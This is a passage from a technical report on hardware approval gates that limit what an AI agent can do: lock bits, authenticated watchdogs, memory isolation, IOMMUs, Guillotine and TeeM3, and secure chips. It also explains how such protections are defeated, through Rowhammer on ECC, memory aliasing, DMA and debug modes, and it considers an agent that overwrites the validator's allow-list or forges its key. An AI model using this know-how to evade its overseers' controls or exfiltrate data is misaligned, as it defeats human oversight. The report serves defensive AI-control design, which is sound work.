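The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) uses a read-write latch to hide a secret. It is an industry standard, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what a chip needs to support it. The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret. After a reset, fixed code in the chip works through these steps:

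1. Read the secret.
2. Hash the first piece of changeable software, such as a boot loader.
3. Compute a new key from the two.
4. Lock the secret until the next reset.
5. Pass the new key to the boot loader and start it.

Bech (2022) gives the computation in *DICE* as CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(code)), where UDS is the chip's secret, CDI is the new key and H is SHA-256. If a validator derived its signing key from the CDI, an attacker who altered its boot loader would get a different key at the next start, and the card would reject approvals signed with it. The attacker also could not compute the old key, because the secret is locked before the altered code runs.

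Lock bits of the write-latch type protect boot firmware on many PCs. On Intel chipsets, a set of registers lists ranges of the flash chip that software may not overwrite, and a bit called FLOCKDN freezes those registers until the next reset. Another bit, D_LCK, protects the memory of system management mode, a processor mode in which firmware runs with more power than the kernel. The boot firmware loads code into that memory and then sets the bit, which hides the memory from everything outside the mode. *The Memory Sinkhole* (Domas, 2015) shows that when a kernel tries to read this memory, the processor returns only ones.

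OpenTitan uses a reversed lock bit, called a write-enable. It starts at 1, which allows changes to the settings it guards. Software can clear it to 0, which locks the settings, but cannot set it back to 1 before the next reset. OpenTitan also has registers that block reading, with a separate read lock for each of several partitions of permanent storage.

Some features called locks are much weaker. The W7500x, a small microcontroller, has a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets the chip if its software stops responding. According to ManualsLib's *W7500x Reference Manual*, the timer's lock register is meant to keep "rogue software" from disabling the timer, but writing the hexadecimal number 1ACCE551 unlocks it. The lock therefore stops a crashed program that writes at random, but not an attacker who has the manual.

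### Cider and Lazarus

Xu and colleagues built Cider, a complete system based on latches and an unusual watchdog timer. It lets a server regain control of small internet-connected devices after an attacker has taken over all their ordinary software. After each reset, Cider's boot code runs before the main firmware. It derives keys with DICE, locks the chip's secret, checks that the server has authorised the device's firmware, write-protects itself and starts the timer.

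Software can normally postpone a watchdog timer by writing to a register, so an attacker in control of the device could postpone it forever. Cider's authenticated watchdog timer accepts only tickets signed by the server, each containing a nonce and the number of seconds to add. If no ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device and Cider's boot code runs again.

In an AI system, the server would be the validator, the ticket would be an approval to keep running, and the timer would be the enforcement point. An attacker with full control of the host could not extend the timer without the server's key. But Cider would not stop the attacker from sending the 2 GB file before the timer expires. The scheme limits how long a hijacked machine can run, much like the off-switch blocks that researchers have proposed for AI chips.

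No existing microcontroller had such a timer, so the team programmed one on a separate board with a chip costing less than $3. The timer needed 200 lines of control code and 3,600 lines of cryptography. Two data wires and a reset wire connected its board to the main board. The team also ran the timer as software on the main processor, isolated by that processor's memory protection.

Lazarus, the successor, is designed for cheaper devices. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) replaced the storage latches and the extra board with software in TrustZone-M, a feature of small Arm processors that separates a trusted "secure world" from everything else. The boot code assigns memory and peripherals to one side or the other, and on the team's chip, nobody can change that assignment until the next reset. An ordinary watchdog timer runs for a few minutes at most, so Lazarus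 restarts it a fixed number of times (ten for a ten-minute limit). It then lets the timer reset the device unless a valid ticket has arrived.

| Board | What acts as the storage latch | Added start-up time | Processing cost with a ticket every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, about $240 (Cider) | Write protection in the flash chip | 0.27 s | 0.28% |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, about $35 (Cider) | Write protection in the flash chip | 0.48 s | 0.32% |
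| Nucleo-L476RG, about $15 (Cider) | A memory firewall in the microcontroller | 4.34 s | 0.64% |
| LPCXpresso55S69 (Lazarus) | TrustZone-M | 1.45 s | 0.80% |

The start-up times assume that the device fetched a boot ticket, the server's permission to start the current firmware, before it restarted. Without one, it has to contact the server first, which raised the delay on the Cider boards to between 5 and 18 seconds. Most of Lazarus's 1.45 seconds is spent on cryptography that the team ran without the chip's accelerator. With one ticket an hour, Lazarus's processing overhead falls to 0.01%. It takes up about 14% of the board's flash.

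These overheads are low enough for almost any server. The boot ticket weakens security, however, because an attacker who takes over after the firmware has fetched one can survive one more reset. Xu and colleagues suggest shortening the timer to compensate. Both teams assume that the server is secure and that the attacker never touches the device.

Under DICE, a legitimate update changes the boot code's hash, which gives the device a new identity that the server cannot predict. Lazarus addresses this by deriving a second secret that stays the same across updates and sharing it with the server when the device is first set up. After an update, the device combines this secret with the hash of the new code to prove its identity. The server does the same calculation, and a matching result also confirms that the device installed the right version.

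An approval gate built this way would also need a fallback for when it loses its connection. If an attacker blocks the network, no tickets arrive and the machine keeps resetting. Cider handles this with a write-protected "safe mode" that runs with the network switched off. In a similar mode, an AI agent would do only work that needs no approval.

### Four ways a lock fails

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of flaw in software and hardware, has four neighbouring entries on lock bits.

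**Software can still change the lock bit after the firmware has set it (CWE-1231).** GCVE's *Improper Prevention of Lock Bit Modification* lists five known vulnerabilities of this type. AMD published one of them, CVE-2025-52536, in February 2026. The flaw is in the firmware for SEV, AMD's technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines, and affects several generations of its EPYC server processors. An attacker who already has high privileges on the machine could install an older version of the firmware.

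AMD rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.7 out of 10, and has released fixes. The record lists no known exploitation. A downgrade can still be serious for an approval gate because it can bring back flaws that a later version fixed. Even if the approval message and its signature are valid, the code that checks them could be outdated and contain those flaws.

**The lock disappears when the power state changes (CWE-1232).** When a computer sleeps, it cuts power to some of its circuits, and their lock bits return to the open state. The firmware has to set them again on waking, before the operating system regains control. Resetting only part of the machine can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues found that software on the HummingBoard could reset the flash chip alone, which removed its write protection while the attacker's code kept running. They fixed this with a second lock in the flash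 chip that opens only with a secret number.

On the chip Lazarus uses, the deepest sleep states stop the clock that drives the watchdog timer, so an attacker could prevent the reset by putting the device to sleep. Huber and colleagues therefore made the power controls accessible only to the secure world, which blocks requests to enter those states.

**There is no lock (CWE-1233).** In August 2026, Christopher Domas followed his earlier work on hidden memory with a tool for older AMD processors, as InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* reports. A processor's protections compare each request's physical address with a list of forbidden ranges. The memory controller then translates the address into a row and column of the memory chips. Domas found that a kernel could change this translation by flipping one bit in a controller register, so that a permitted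 address passes the checks but leads to a protected cell.

The attacker first has to find out how the changed translation maps addresses. The tool changes the translation, writes a marker, restores the translation and searches for the marker. Each match gives two addresses for the same memory cell. Every bit of the translated address is a fixed combination of bits from the original, so a program can work out the whole mapping from a handful of pairs. Domas used the tool to read the memory of system management mode and of AMD's separate security processor, and it can also write there.

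According to CodeKK's *skitter-creek-bath-salts*, a copy of the project's documentation, Domas developed and tested the attack on AMD Family 16h, a line of low-power processors that first went on sale in 2013. The Family 16h datasheets show that these registers cannot be locked. AMD's documentation for Family 17h and later omits the registers, so the result does not establish whether current processors have the flaw. The attack requires control of the kernel.

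An approval stored in a latch on the network card is outside the memory that Domas rearranged. But the protections he defeated failed because a register beneath them had no lock, and an unlocked register that selects which port the data leaves by could defeat the card's protections in the same way. Memory modules can lack locks too. ThreatCluster's *New RAM Attack Bypasses Windows Security Without Physical Access* (2026) describes an attack through their unprotected configuration chips.

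**Debug mode overrides the lock (CWE-1234).** Engineers need access to a chip's internals during development, so they sometimes write the rule like this:

```
allow_write = write_request AND (NOT locked OR debug_mode)
```

Anyone who can switch on debug mode can bypass the lock. The debug connection often has a legitimate use in the factory. Lazarus's setup script, for example, uses it to read a device's shared secret at first boot. A manufacturer can permanently disable the connection before shipping. If repair staff will need it later, the manufacturer can instead design the chip to erase its keys and clear any approval before debug mode starts.

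### How to test a lock

Reading the lock bit is the obvious test and a weak one, since it shows only that the firmware set the bit. CHIPSEC, an open-source tool for checking the firmware security of PCs, includes many tests of this type. A fuller test tries to defeat the lock:

1. List every register that can affect the protected action, including those that control routing, power and reset, and check that each has a lock.
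2. Set the lock and try to write the opposite value to each register, then to the lock bit itself.
3. Attempt the forbidden action as well, such as overwriting the flash or sending a file, in case the register reports a value that the hardware ignores.
4. Repeat the attempts from application code, from the kernel, from a device that uses DMA and through the debug connection.
5. Repeat them after sleep, after a reset of each chip separately, after a firmware update and after a power cut in the middle of each.
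6. Reset the whole machine and check that the lock opens, so that trusted code can still install updates.

The last step would have revealed another fault that Xu and colleagues encountered. On the Raspberry Pi board, the flash chip's reset pin was not connected to the processor's reset signal, so the write protection stayed on after a reset. They fixed it by soldering on a wire.

The approval latch is small enough for a designer to test every case. Its eight-bit state has 256 possible values, and its eight input signals (request, approve, refuse, start, finished, expiry, fault and reset) have 256 combinations. A computer can simulate all 65,536 cases in less than a second. The designer checks that whenever the result is "approved", the previous state was either "approved" already or "pending" with the validator's signal present. This satisfies Anderson's third requirement for the latch,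 but not for the circuit that checks the 92-byte approval message. That circuit has 2⁷³⁶ possible inputs, too many to test, so the designer needs a mathematical proof or has to rely on a sample of tests.

Simulation also covers only the chip. Both reset faults that Xu and colleagues found were in how the boards connected their chips, so the tests have to run on the finished board, and again whenever the manufacturer changes the board's wiring or flash chip.

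## Memory protection on a shared machine

A company may run the validator on the same machine as the agent because a second computer costs money and adds delay. The two programs then share processor cores, memory chips and devices. All of the validator's approval state sits in ordinary memory, where the agent's code could try to overwrite it.

Suppose the validator keeps a list of permitted servers in memory, and the agent tries to add a server of its own. If that write succeeds, the 2 GB transfer will satisfy the validator's rules, and the validator will send the network card a genuine approval. Several layers of hardware can block the write, and they differ mainly in who can switch them off.

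### One forbidden write

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into the physical addresses of actual memory cells. The kernel keeps a page table for each program, typically with one entry for each 4 KB page of memory. Each entry holds a physical address and a few permission bits, such as one that controls whether the program can write to the page. No entry in the agent's table points to the validator's list. If a script tries to use an address that has no entry, the processor stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which normally ends the program.

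An attacker who controls the kernel can add the missing entry. A badly designed driver can give an attacker the same access without a full takeover of the kernel. WinPmem, a Windows driver that forensic investigators use to copy a computer's memory, can read any physical address by design, according to Insinuator's *White Paper 73 Analyzing WinpMem Driver Vulnerabilities* (2025). Read access is enough to defeat an approval gate if the attacker finds the validator's signing key in memory.

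A hypervisor adds a second set of page tables beneath the kernel's. The kernel's tables then lead only to intermediate addresses, which the hypervisor's tables translate into physical ones. A kernel can still add any entry to its own tables, but it cannot write to the validator's memory unless the hypervisor's tables map one of that kernel's intermediate addresses to it.

Windows uses this method in virtualisation-based security (VBS). The hypervisor runs a small "secure kernel" beside the ordinary one and prevents the ordinary kernel from accessing the secure kernel's memory. A related feature, memory integrity, allows only trusted code to run in the ordinary kernel. Windows updates began switching on both features on eligible PCs in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026*. A validator protected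 by VBS should therefore survive an attacker with administrator rights if the hypervisor is sound.

RISC-V, an open processor design, has a simpler mechanism called physical memory protection (PMP). Each core usually has 8 or 16 entries that specify ranges of physical addresses and what the core may do with them. PMP checks the address after translation, so an attacker can't bypass it by changing the page tables. Each entry also has a lock bit, and a locked entry applies even to firmware at the highest privilege level. The write to the validator's list then fails even if the attacker controls all the software on the agent's cores.

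Lazarus used the version of Arm's TrustZone for small processors. On larger ones, every memory request carries a bit that shows whether it came from the secure world or the normal world, and a controller in front of the memory blocks normal-world requests for secure addresses. The validator would run in the secure world, and the agent and its kernel in the normal one. But other trusted software often shares the secure world, so a flaw in a payment program, for example, could expose the validator. The two worlds also take turns on the same cores. Asmussen, Haas and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeeM3* that this makes such designs vulnerable to side channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from indirect effects, such as how long a memory access takes.

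CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds protection into the pointers that programs use to refer to memory. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, combines an address with bounds, permissions and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. Code can narrow a capability but not widen it, and writing ordinary data over one clears its tag. A script that works out the address of the validator's list still can't write to it, because the processor requires a valid capability and the script has only a number. CHERI can separate two components inside a single program, where page tables don't help. But the software must be recompiled, and the code that hands out capabilities at start-up has to be trustworthy. Arm has made a prototype CHERI processor called Morello.

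### A memory map, with and without the IOMMU

Page tables, PMP and CHERI check instructions that run on a processor core. A network card that uses DMA bypasses all three, so the machine also needs an IOMMU, which checks the addresses that devices use.

In one example, a machine has 16 GB of memory and four cores. The agent and its kernel run on three cores, and the validator runs on the fourth. The list of permitted servers is stored at the 15.5 GB mark in memory.

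| Physical addresses | Contents | Agent's cores | Validator's core | Network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 GB | The agent, its tools and its kernel | Read, write, run | None | None |
| 12–15 GB | Outgoing files, requests and approvals | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| 15–16 GB | The validator, its keys and rules, and the IOMMU's tables | None | Read, write, run | None |

Locked PMP entries enforce the two columns for the cores, and the IOMMU enforces the column for the card. Incoming traffic would need another region that the card can write to. The IOMMU's tables are in the validator's region because an attacker who controls the agent's kernel could otherwise rewrite them. For the same reason, PMP must block the agent's cores from accessing the IOMMU's control registers.

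Suppose the boot code sets up PMP correctly but leaves out the IOMMU entry for the network card. If the IOMMU blocks every device that has no entry, the card cannot read the outgoing file, and the engineers will notice at the first test. If the IOMMU is off, or lets unlisted devices through, everything seems to work, but an attacker in the agent's kernel can direct the card to store an incoming packet at 15.5 GB. The card then overwrites the list of permitted servers, and PMP doesn't stop it because no core made the write.

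Firmware can also report that DMA protection is active when it isn't. In December 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, described this fault in some motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Their firmware failed to turn on the IOMMU properly during early start-up, so someone who plugged in a malicious device could read or change memory before the operating system loaded its own defences. The remedy is a firmware update. A validator that starts early is particularly exposed, because an attacker could alter its code or rules before any later check runs.

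### Giving the validator its own cores

Programs that take turns on one core share its caches and many less visible parts, even with a perfect memory map. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) argues that cores have become too complex for anyone to reason reliably about isolation inside them, and proposes dividing a cloud server into slices instead. Each customer gets whole cores, a fixed block of memory and a share of each device, and runs an operating system with full privileges and no hypervisor beneath it.

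Lockable registers on each core limit which addresses it can reach and which other cores it can interrupt. Resetting a core unlocks its registers, and only a small trusted program on a separate management core can reset a customer's core. After the reset, a trusted loader sets the limits, locks them and starts the customer's software. The trusted program and the loader total 4,826 lines of code. The team kept them small so that a mathematical proof of correctness would be feasible, though it did not attempt one.

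The RISC-V version ran on a physical board, using PMP entries as the lockable registers. The board could not reset cores individually, so the secure version fixed the slices at start-up and kept them until the whole board restarted. This is a serious limitation for a cloud provider, whose customers change, but hardly matters for an approval gate, since the validator can stay where it is. The board's lack of an IOMMU matters more, because the team could not test whether the design stops forbidden DMA.

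A slice still shares some hardware with its neighbours. When one slice kept filling the shared cache, a program in the other slice ran almost 50% slower. An agent could slow down a validator in the same way. Dividing the cache between the slices reduced the slowdown to less than 5%.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies the same principle to AI models that may try to escape. Its design has "model cores" and "hypervisor cores" with separate memory, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The agent would therefore have no address it could use to reach the validator's list. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, inspect and change its memory, or cut its power.

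The model cannot operate any device directly. It writes a request into a small shared region of memory and interrupts a hypervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device if it finds nothing wrong. The hypervisor core is the enforcement point, and the validator is a "misbehavior detector" whose workings the design does not specify. Seven human administrators oversee the detector. At least five must agree to relax the restrictions on a model, but three can tighten them. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators either to loosen its restrictions or to prevent the others from tightening them.

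Guillotine may add a lot of overhead, because most of an AI model's computation happens on graphics processors and every request to one would have to pass through a hypervisor core. The design also stops model cores from creating new executable code, which would interfere with the many AI programs that compile code as they run.

M3, a design from the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, moves the checks out of the cores. It divides a chip into tiles, each containing a core, an accelerator, a device or memory. A trusted communication unit (TCU) connects each tile to the rest of the chip and blocks all communication except through channels the kernel has opened. Devices also sit behind TCUs, so the TCUs check DMA as well as traffic from the cores.

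In the original M3, an attacker who took over the kernel could open a channel to the validator's memory. TeeM3, the 2026 version, prevents this in two ways. The TCU at the memory records which tiles own each protected region, and a lock bit stops the kernel from changing this record. Another lock bit protects the validator's channels, so the kernel can propose changes to them, but each change takes effect only if the program on the validator's tile accepts it.

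The kernel can still reset the validator's tile, for example after a crash. Without another safeguard, it could then start its own program there and send messages to the network card over the old channel. To prevent this, TeeM3 counts each tile's resets, and a channel stops working once the count differs from what it was when the kernel opened the channel.

These designs have reached very different stages.

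| Design | What exists | What the team measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core slicing on RISC-V | Slices on a real board | The same speed as without slicing | Protection against DMA; resets of single cores |
| Core slicing on Intel | Slices on a workstation | Virtual machines up to 12% slower than running without virtualisation | All enforcement between slices |
| Guillotine | A written proposal | Nothing | A prototype |
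| M3 with an AI accelerator (2025) | The layout of an 11-tile chip | The TCU takes up 7.7% of the accelerator's tile | Speed measurements |
| TeeM3 (2026) | A version on a reprogrammable chip at 80–100 MHz | Main-memory access less than 1.5% slower; a tile's internal memory up to 20% slower | A version at normal processor speeds |

*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, by Pauls, Haas and Verma, describes the 2025 chip and shows that the checks need little chip area, even next to an accelerator. TeeM3 is the most complete of these designs and the closest to what an approval gate needs. In one TeeM3 test, a database ran equally fast with and without the protection. But the prototype's cores are many times slower than a server's, so this result may not hold on a commercial chip.

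### Two addresses for one memory cell

An address check works only if each memory cell has a single physical address. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains that malicious software could use a second address for the same cell, called an alias, to bypass the range checks around an enclave. Domas's attack on older AMD processors created aliases by changing a register in the memory controller. False information from the memory module can also create aliases.

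Each memory module carries a small configuration chip that reports the module's size when the machine starts. If someone alters this chip to report 32 GB for the 16 GB module in the example, the processor accepts addresses that have no memory cells of their own. In the simplest case, the module ignores the extra address bit, so the address at 31.5 GB leads to the same cell as the one at 15.5 GB, where the validator stores its list.

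The attack's success depends partly on how the designer wrote the map. If PMP allows the agent's cores to use only 0–15 GB, it will block the write to 31.5 GB. If the boot code instead gives the agent all the memory the machine reports except the validator's region, PMP will allow the write. The stricter map is better but not a complete defence, because real memory controllers often scramble the address bits, which may put an alias inside the permitted range.

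The BadRAM attack of 2024 used a false module size to break SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines from the hypervisor. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. In AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the company lists three alternative preconditions:

- physical access to the machine
- control of the kernel on a machine whose memory module does not lock its configuration chip
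- control of the mechanism that authorises firmware updates

The aliasing flaw affects AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and lets an attacker overwrite a protected virtual machine's memory. AMD's updated firmware checks for aliases after each reset and adds the result to the attestation report, so a remote party can refuse to trust a machine that has not passed. AMD plans no fix for a later aliasing attack that requires physical access to the motherboard, because its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* places the attack outside the threats SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

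*Download More RAM* (Collins, Chothia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an aliasing attack on Windows PCs that is carried out entirely in software. It requires administrator rights and a memory module whose configuration chip can be modified, and it gives the attacker access to all memory, including the secure kernel's. A single script from the paper creates the aliases, restarts the PC and disables its antivirus program without further input. An AI agent with administrator rights could run a script like this.

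University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) reports a survey of popular consumer memory modules, which found that Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one product line with no write protection. The three companies account for 55% of the market for high-performance consumer memory, but the share of vulnerable modules could be much lower, since some G.Skill lines are safe. Modules from Crucial, Kingston and HyperX had partial write protection, which was enough to block the attack. Because the brand alone does not show whether a module is vulnerable, Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* advises owners to look up their exact model.

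Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and released a fix on April 14, 2026 (*MSRC_CVE-2026-23670*, 2026). The fix protects PCs against the current form of the attack only if they use Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to run at start-up, so Collins and colleagues describe it as partial. Corsair now offers a tool that locks the configuration chip on modules people already own, and the free program HWiNFO can do the same for other brands. Locking the chip is the better remedy because it removes the cause, but if a validator relies on VBS, the PC's owner should also install Microsoft's fix.

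The survey covered consumer memory, so it provides little evidence about the servers that run most AI agents. A server's owner can still apply the same two defences by buying modules that lock their configuration chips and searching for aliases at every start.

### Changing a key without writing to it

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough in a short time, the neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. An attacker can cause it by accessing only its own memory, which every mechanism in this section permits, and the bits that flip can belong to the validator.

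Servers have some protection because their error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, were the first to defeat this protection on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. They attacked Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake servers with Hynix memory modules. The attacker only needs to be able to run code on the machine, without special privileges.

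In Intel's error-correcting code, some valid values differ in only four bits. If an attacker flips two of those four, the memory controller may "correct" the other two, turning one valid value into another. The processor then receives wrong data with no sign of an error.

Changing a bit this way took an average of 2.5 hours on an idle server, with no crashes in ten runs. With another program running, it took about 10 hours, and five of the ten runs crashed the server. An agent that works for days has enough time even on a busy server.

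The team then attacked a 1,024-bit RSA public key in the server's memory. Changing a few bits of the large number in the key often produces a number with smaller factors, which are easier to find. The team factored some of the altered numbers in under 100 seconds, and the slowest took 55 minutes. It used the factors to compute a matching private key, and the server accepted messages signed with that key. An attacker could do the same to the validator's public key in an approval gate and then sign its own approvals. Longer keys would make the altered number harder to factor on average, but the team did not test them.

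Intel and the motherboard maker ASRock both considered the attack out of scope. The server logs the errors it corrects during the attack, so an operator who watches for a sudden rise in errors has a good chance of noticing. Researchers have proposed replacing the check bits with a cryptographic hash, which would detect almost any combination of bit flips but requires new hardware.

The simplest defence for an approval gate is to keep the public key out of main memory, for example in a locked register on the network card. If the key has to stay in main memory, the enforcement point can compare the key's hash with a copy in read-only memory before each use. The validator's rules and counters need similar checks, since one flipped bit could add a server to the list.

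Another defence is to leave unused rows between the agent's memory and the validator's. The designer must then know how addresses map to rows in the chip, because neighbouring rows on these Intel servers can have widely separated addresses. The stronger isolation designs do not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues list Rowhammer among the attacks that remain against core slicing, and Asmussen and colleagues exclude it from the threats TeeM3 is meant to stop. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that error correction does not reliably stop Rowhammer on Nvidia's workstation graphics cards.

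## Secure microcontrollers and physical confirmation

Rowhammer works because the agent and the validator store their data in the same memory chips. A secure microcontroller, which is a small separate processor with its own memory, keeps the validator's keys and rules off the shared machine. Other chips can reach it only by sending messages.

### Inside the chip

Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the main chip of iPhones and recent Macs, has all the parts such a design needs. Despite its name, it is a secure microcontroller, not an enclave in the sense used elsewhere in this report. According to Apple, the processor runs only its own software, so malicious code cannot share a core with it and observe its timing. It also has its own random number generator, which an approval gate needs to generate nonces.

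That generator also produces the device's root key in the factory. The key is stored in fuses, which the chip can change only once. Separate circuits encrypt with keys derived from the root key, and the Secure Enclave's own software can use these circuits but cannot read the keys. An attacker who took over that software could misuse the keys until someone noticed, but couldn't copy them to another machine.

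The Secure Enclave keeps its working data in the device's ordinary memory chips. Its hardware encrypts each block and adds a message authentication code (MAC), and newer models also detect old copies of a block. If Rowhammer flipped a bit in a block, the MAC would no longer match, and the Secure Enclave would stop accepting requests until the device restarted. The attacker could block approvals this way but could not change the rules.

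### One request through the mailbox

Messages to a secure microcontroller usually pass through a mailbox, a small buffer with a few control registers. Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, has one that holds 256 KiB. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project, describes the protocol. With a validator behind a mailbox of this type, a request to send the 2 GB file would go as follows:

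1. Software on the host reads the lock register. If the value is 0, the hardware changes it to 1 and reserves the mailbox for that requester.
2. The host writes a command code, the length of the request and the request itself, which contains the file's hash, the destination, and the network card's serial number and nonce.
3. The host writes to the "execute" register, which interrupts the secure chip.
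4. The chip copies the request into its private memory and checks it against the rules. If the rules allow the transfer, the chip raises its counter from 41 to 42 and computes the tag.
5. The chip writes the 92-byte approval into the mailbox and changes the status register to "data ready".
6. The host reads the approval, clears the "execute" register to release the lock, and passes the approval to the network card.

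Caliptra's hardware identifies the device behind each request and accepts data only from the device that holds the lock. But one identity may cover a whole processor that runs the agent alongside legitimate software, so the chip has to treat every request as potentially hostile. A requester could also block all approvals by taking the lock and never releasing it, so the firmware needs a way to clear a lock that has been held too long.

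A more basic problem is that the chip receives only the file's hash, so it can check the server against a list but can't tell whether the file is confidential. Sending the whole 2 GB file would take about 7,600 mailbox loads. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra needs 2.5 milliseconds to hash 128 KiB when its small processor feeds data to the hashing circuit. At that rate, hashing alone would take 39 seconds.

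A validator that reads files, such as another AI model, therefore has to run on a larger machine and have the secure chip sign its approvals. The chip must then verify that each decision came from the validator. If it signs whatever the host submits, an attacker on the host can get validly signed approvals without learning the key.

### Five types of secure chip

The most common secure chip in PCs is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which Windows 11 requires. It follows a public standard and comes either as a separate chip on the motherboard or as firmware in a protected part of the main processor. Hardware security modules (HSMs) are larger devices that banks and certificate authorities use to hold their most valuable keys.

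| Type | What code it runs | Where it keeps counters |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | A fixed set of standard commands | In permanent memory, as 64-bit values |
| Secure Enclave | Apple's signed software | In a storage chip with a private connection |
| OpenTitan | Firmware that the chip's owner signs | In its own flash memory or fuses |
| Caliptra | Signed standard firmware, which adopters are meant to leave unmodified | In fuses |
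| HSM | The maker's firmware and, on some models, the customer's programs | In its protected internal memory |

A company that wants to run its own validator inside the chip would consider OpenTitan or a programmable HSM, because the other devices can store the signing key and a counter but cannot check an action against the company's rules.

Caliptra's start-up code rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter value stored in the fuses, even if the signature is valid. Each counter must support at least 64 steps. That is enough for firmware versions, but a gate that used one step per approval would exhaust a 64-step counter in about a minute at one approval a second.

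Caliptra signs fast enough for most gates. At 400 MHz, its hardware produces a common type of elliptic-curve signature, ECDSA P-384, in 2.33 milliseconds, or 428 signatures a second. That time includes protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use, which makes the main calculation 50% longer. A message authentication code (MAC) for a message as short as an approval takes about 5 microseconds, so the same chip could produce around 207,000 MACs a second.

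Discrete TPMs are usually much slower than Caliptra, often taking tens or hundreds of milliseconds per signature, while large HSMs can produce thousands a second. Any of these is fast enough for the 2 GB upload, but only a large HSM could sign separate approvals for thousands of small database changes a second.

OpenTitan has a separate coprocessor for signatures. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) accelerator hardware extensions for post-quantum cryptography* recommends using this coprocessor instead of the main core wherever speed or side-channel resistance matters. The first production chips can also check SLH-DSA signatures, which are large and hash-based, at startup.

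### Recording that an approval was used

A TPM has extend-only registers, called platform configuration registers, that software cannot set to a value of its choice. As Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, explain, software can only add an entry, and the TPM then computes:

new value = H(old value ‖ entry)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the network card adds the hash of each approval it uses. After approvals 42 and 43, the register holds H(H(0 ‖ *a*₄₂) ‖ *a*₄₃). An auditor with the full list of approvals can recompute this value and compare it with the one the TPM signed. If an attacker deletes approval 42 from the list or changes the order, the values no longer match.

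The register returns to zero whenever the TPM resets, but the TPM's 64-bit counters can only go up. According to *NV Indexes*, a new counter starts from the highest value that any counter on that TPM has ever had, so an attacker can't lower a counter by deleting and recreating it. The reference code in TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) also rejects an increment from an unauthorised caller.

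The two records are more useful together. If the counter has advanced by eight since the last audit but the register accounts for only five approvals, either someone has reset the TPM or a power cut has interrupted the process.

A TPM can protect only the entries it receives, so the network card should update the TPM without relying on host software, then wait for an authenticated reply before sending the file.

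Apple's storage chip also advances its counter before it checks each passcode guess. After too many wrong guesses, it erases the data that the passcode protects.

Extend-only registers can also reveal a temporary change to the validator's code. CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three firmware versions, in which A and C are good and B is flawed. An attacker could install B, misuse it and then install C. A report on the current firmware would show only C. Caliptra also keeps a cumulative register of all firmware since the last cold start, and B cannot remove its entry from it. An approval gate could reject every approval from a validator with B in its history.

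### A button that software cannot press

For rare and serious actions, the validator can be a person. A dialog box with an "Approve" button is a weak way to get that person's approval, particularly when an AI agent operates the computer by clicking, because the agent could click the button itself.

iPhones since the iPhone X and all Macs with Apple's own processors have a button physically connected directly to the Secure Enclave. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* says the connection is designed so that even software in the kernel cannot fake a press. Double-pressing an iPhone's side button confirms an Apple Pay purchase made with Face ID. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) explains that an on-screen confirmation would be only as secure as the operating system, since malware could fake the tap.

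A button press shows that someone agreed, but it doesn't show what they agreed to. If the operating system draws the prompt, an attacker who controls the operating system could display a harmless transfer and submit a different one for approval.

Android Protected Confirmation also protects the screen. A trusted part of the phone's processor displays the message and, if the user agrees, signs the text that was on the screen. The signature ties the approval to what the user saw, although the user may not understand it. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* warns that the guarantee depends on the phone maker building the feature correctly.

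The future of Android Protected Confirmation is uncertain. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's code, marked the feature as deprecated because few app developers used it and it was expensive for phone makers to maintain. Each maker had to write its own display code for the trusted part of the processor. According to the change, the more common alternatives were less secure. Bires then removed the deprecation notice in *Merge "Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"" into main*, and a page that Android Developers updated in September 2025 still describes the feature for "supported devices". A company could use it on phones it selects for its approvers, but an employee's own phone may not support it.

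### Security keys for agents' actions

A security key is a small device, usually with a USB connector, that holds a private key and signs only after someone touches it. Makers first sold these keys for logging in, and in 2026 they began to promote them for approving AI agents' actions.

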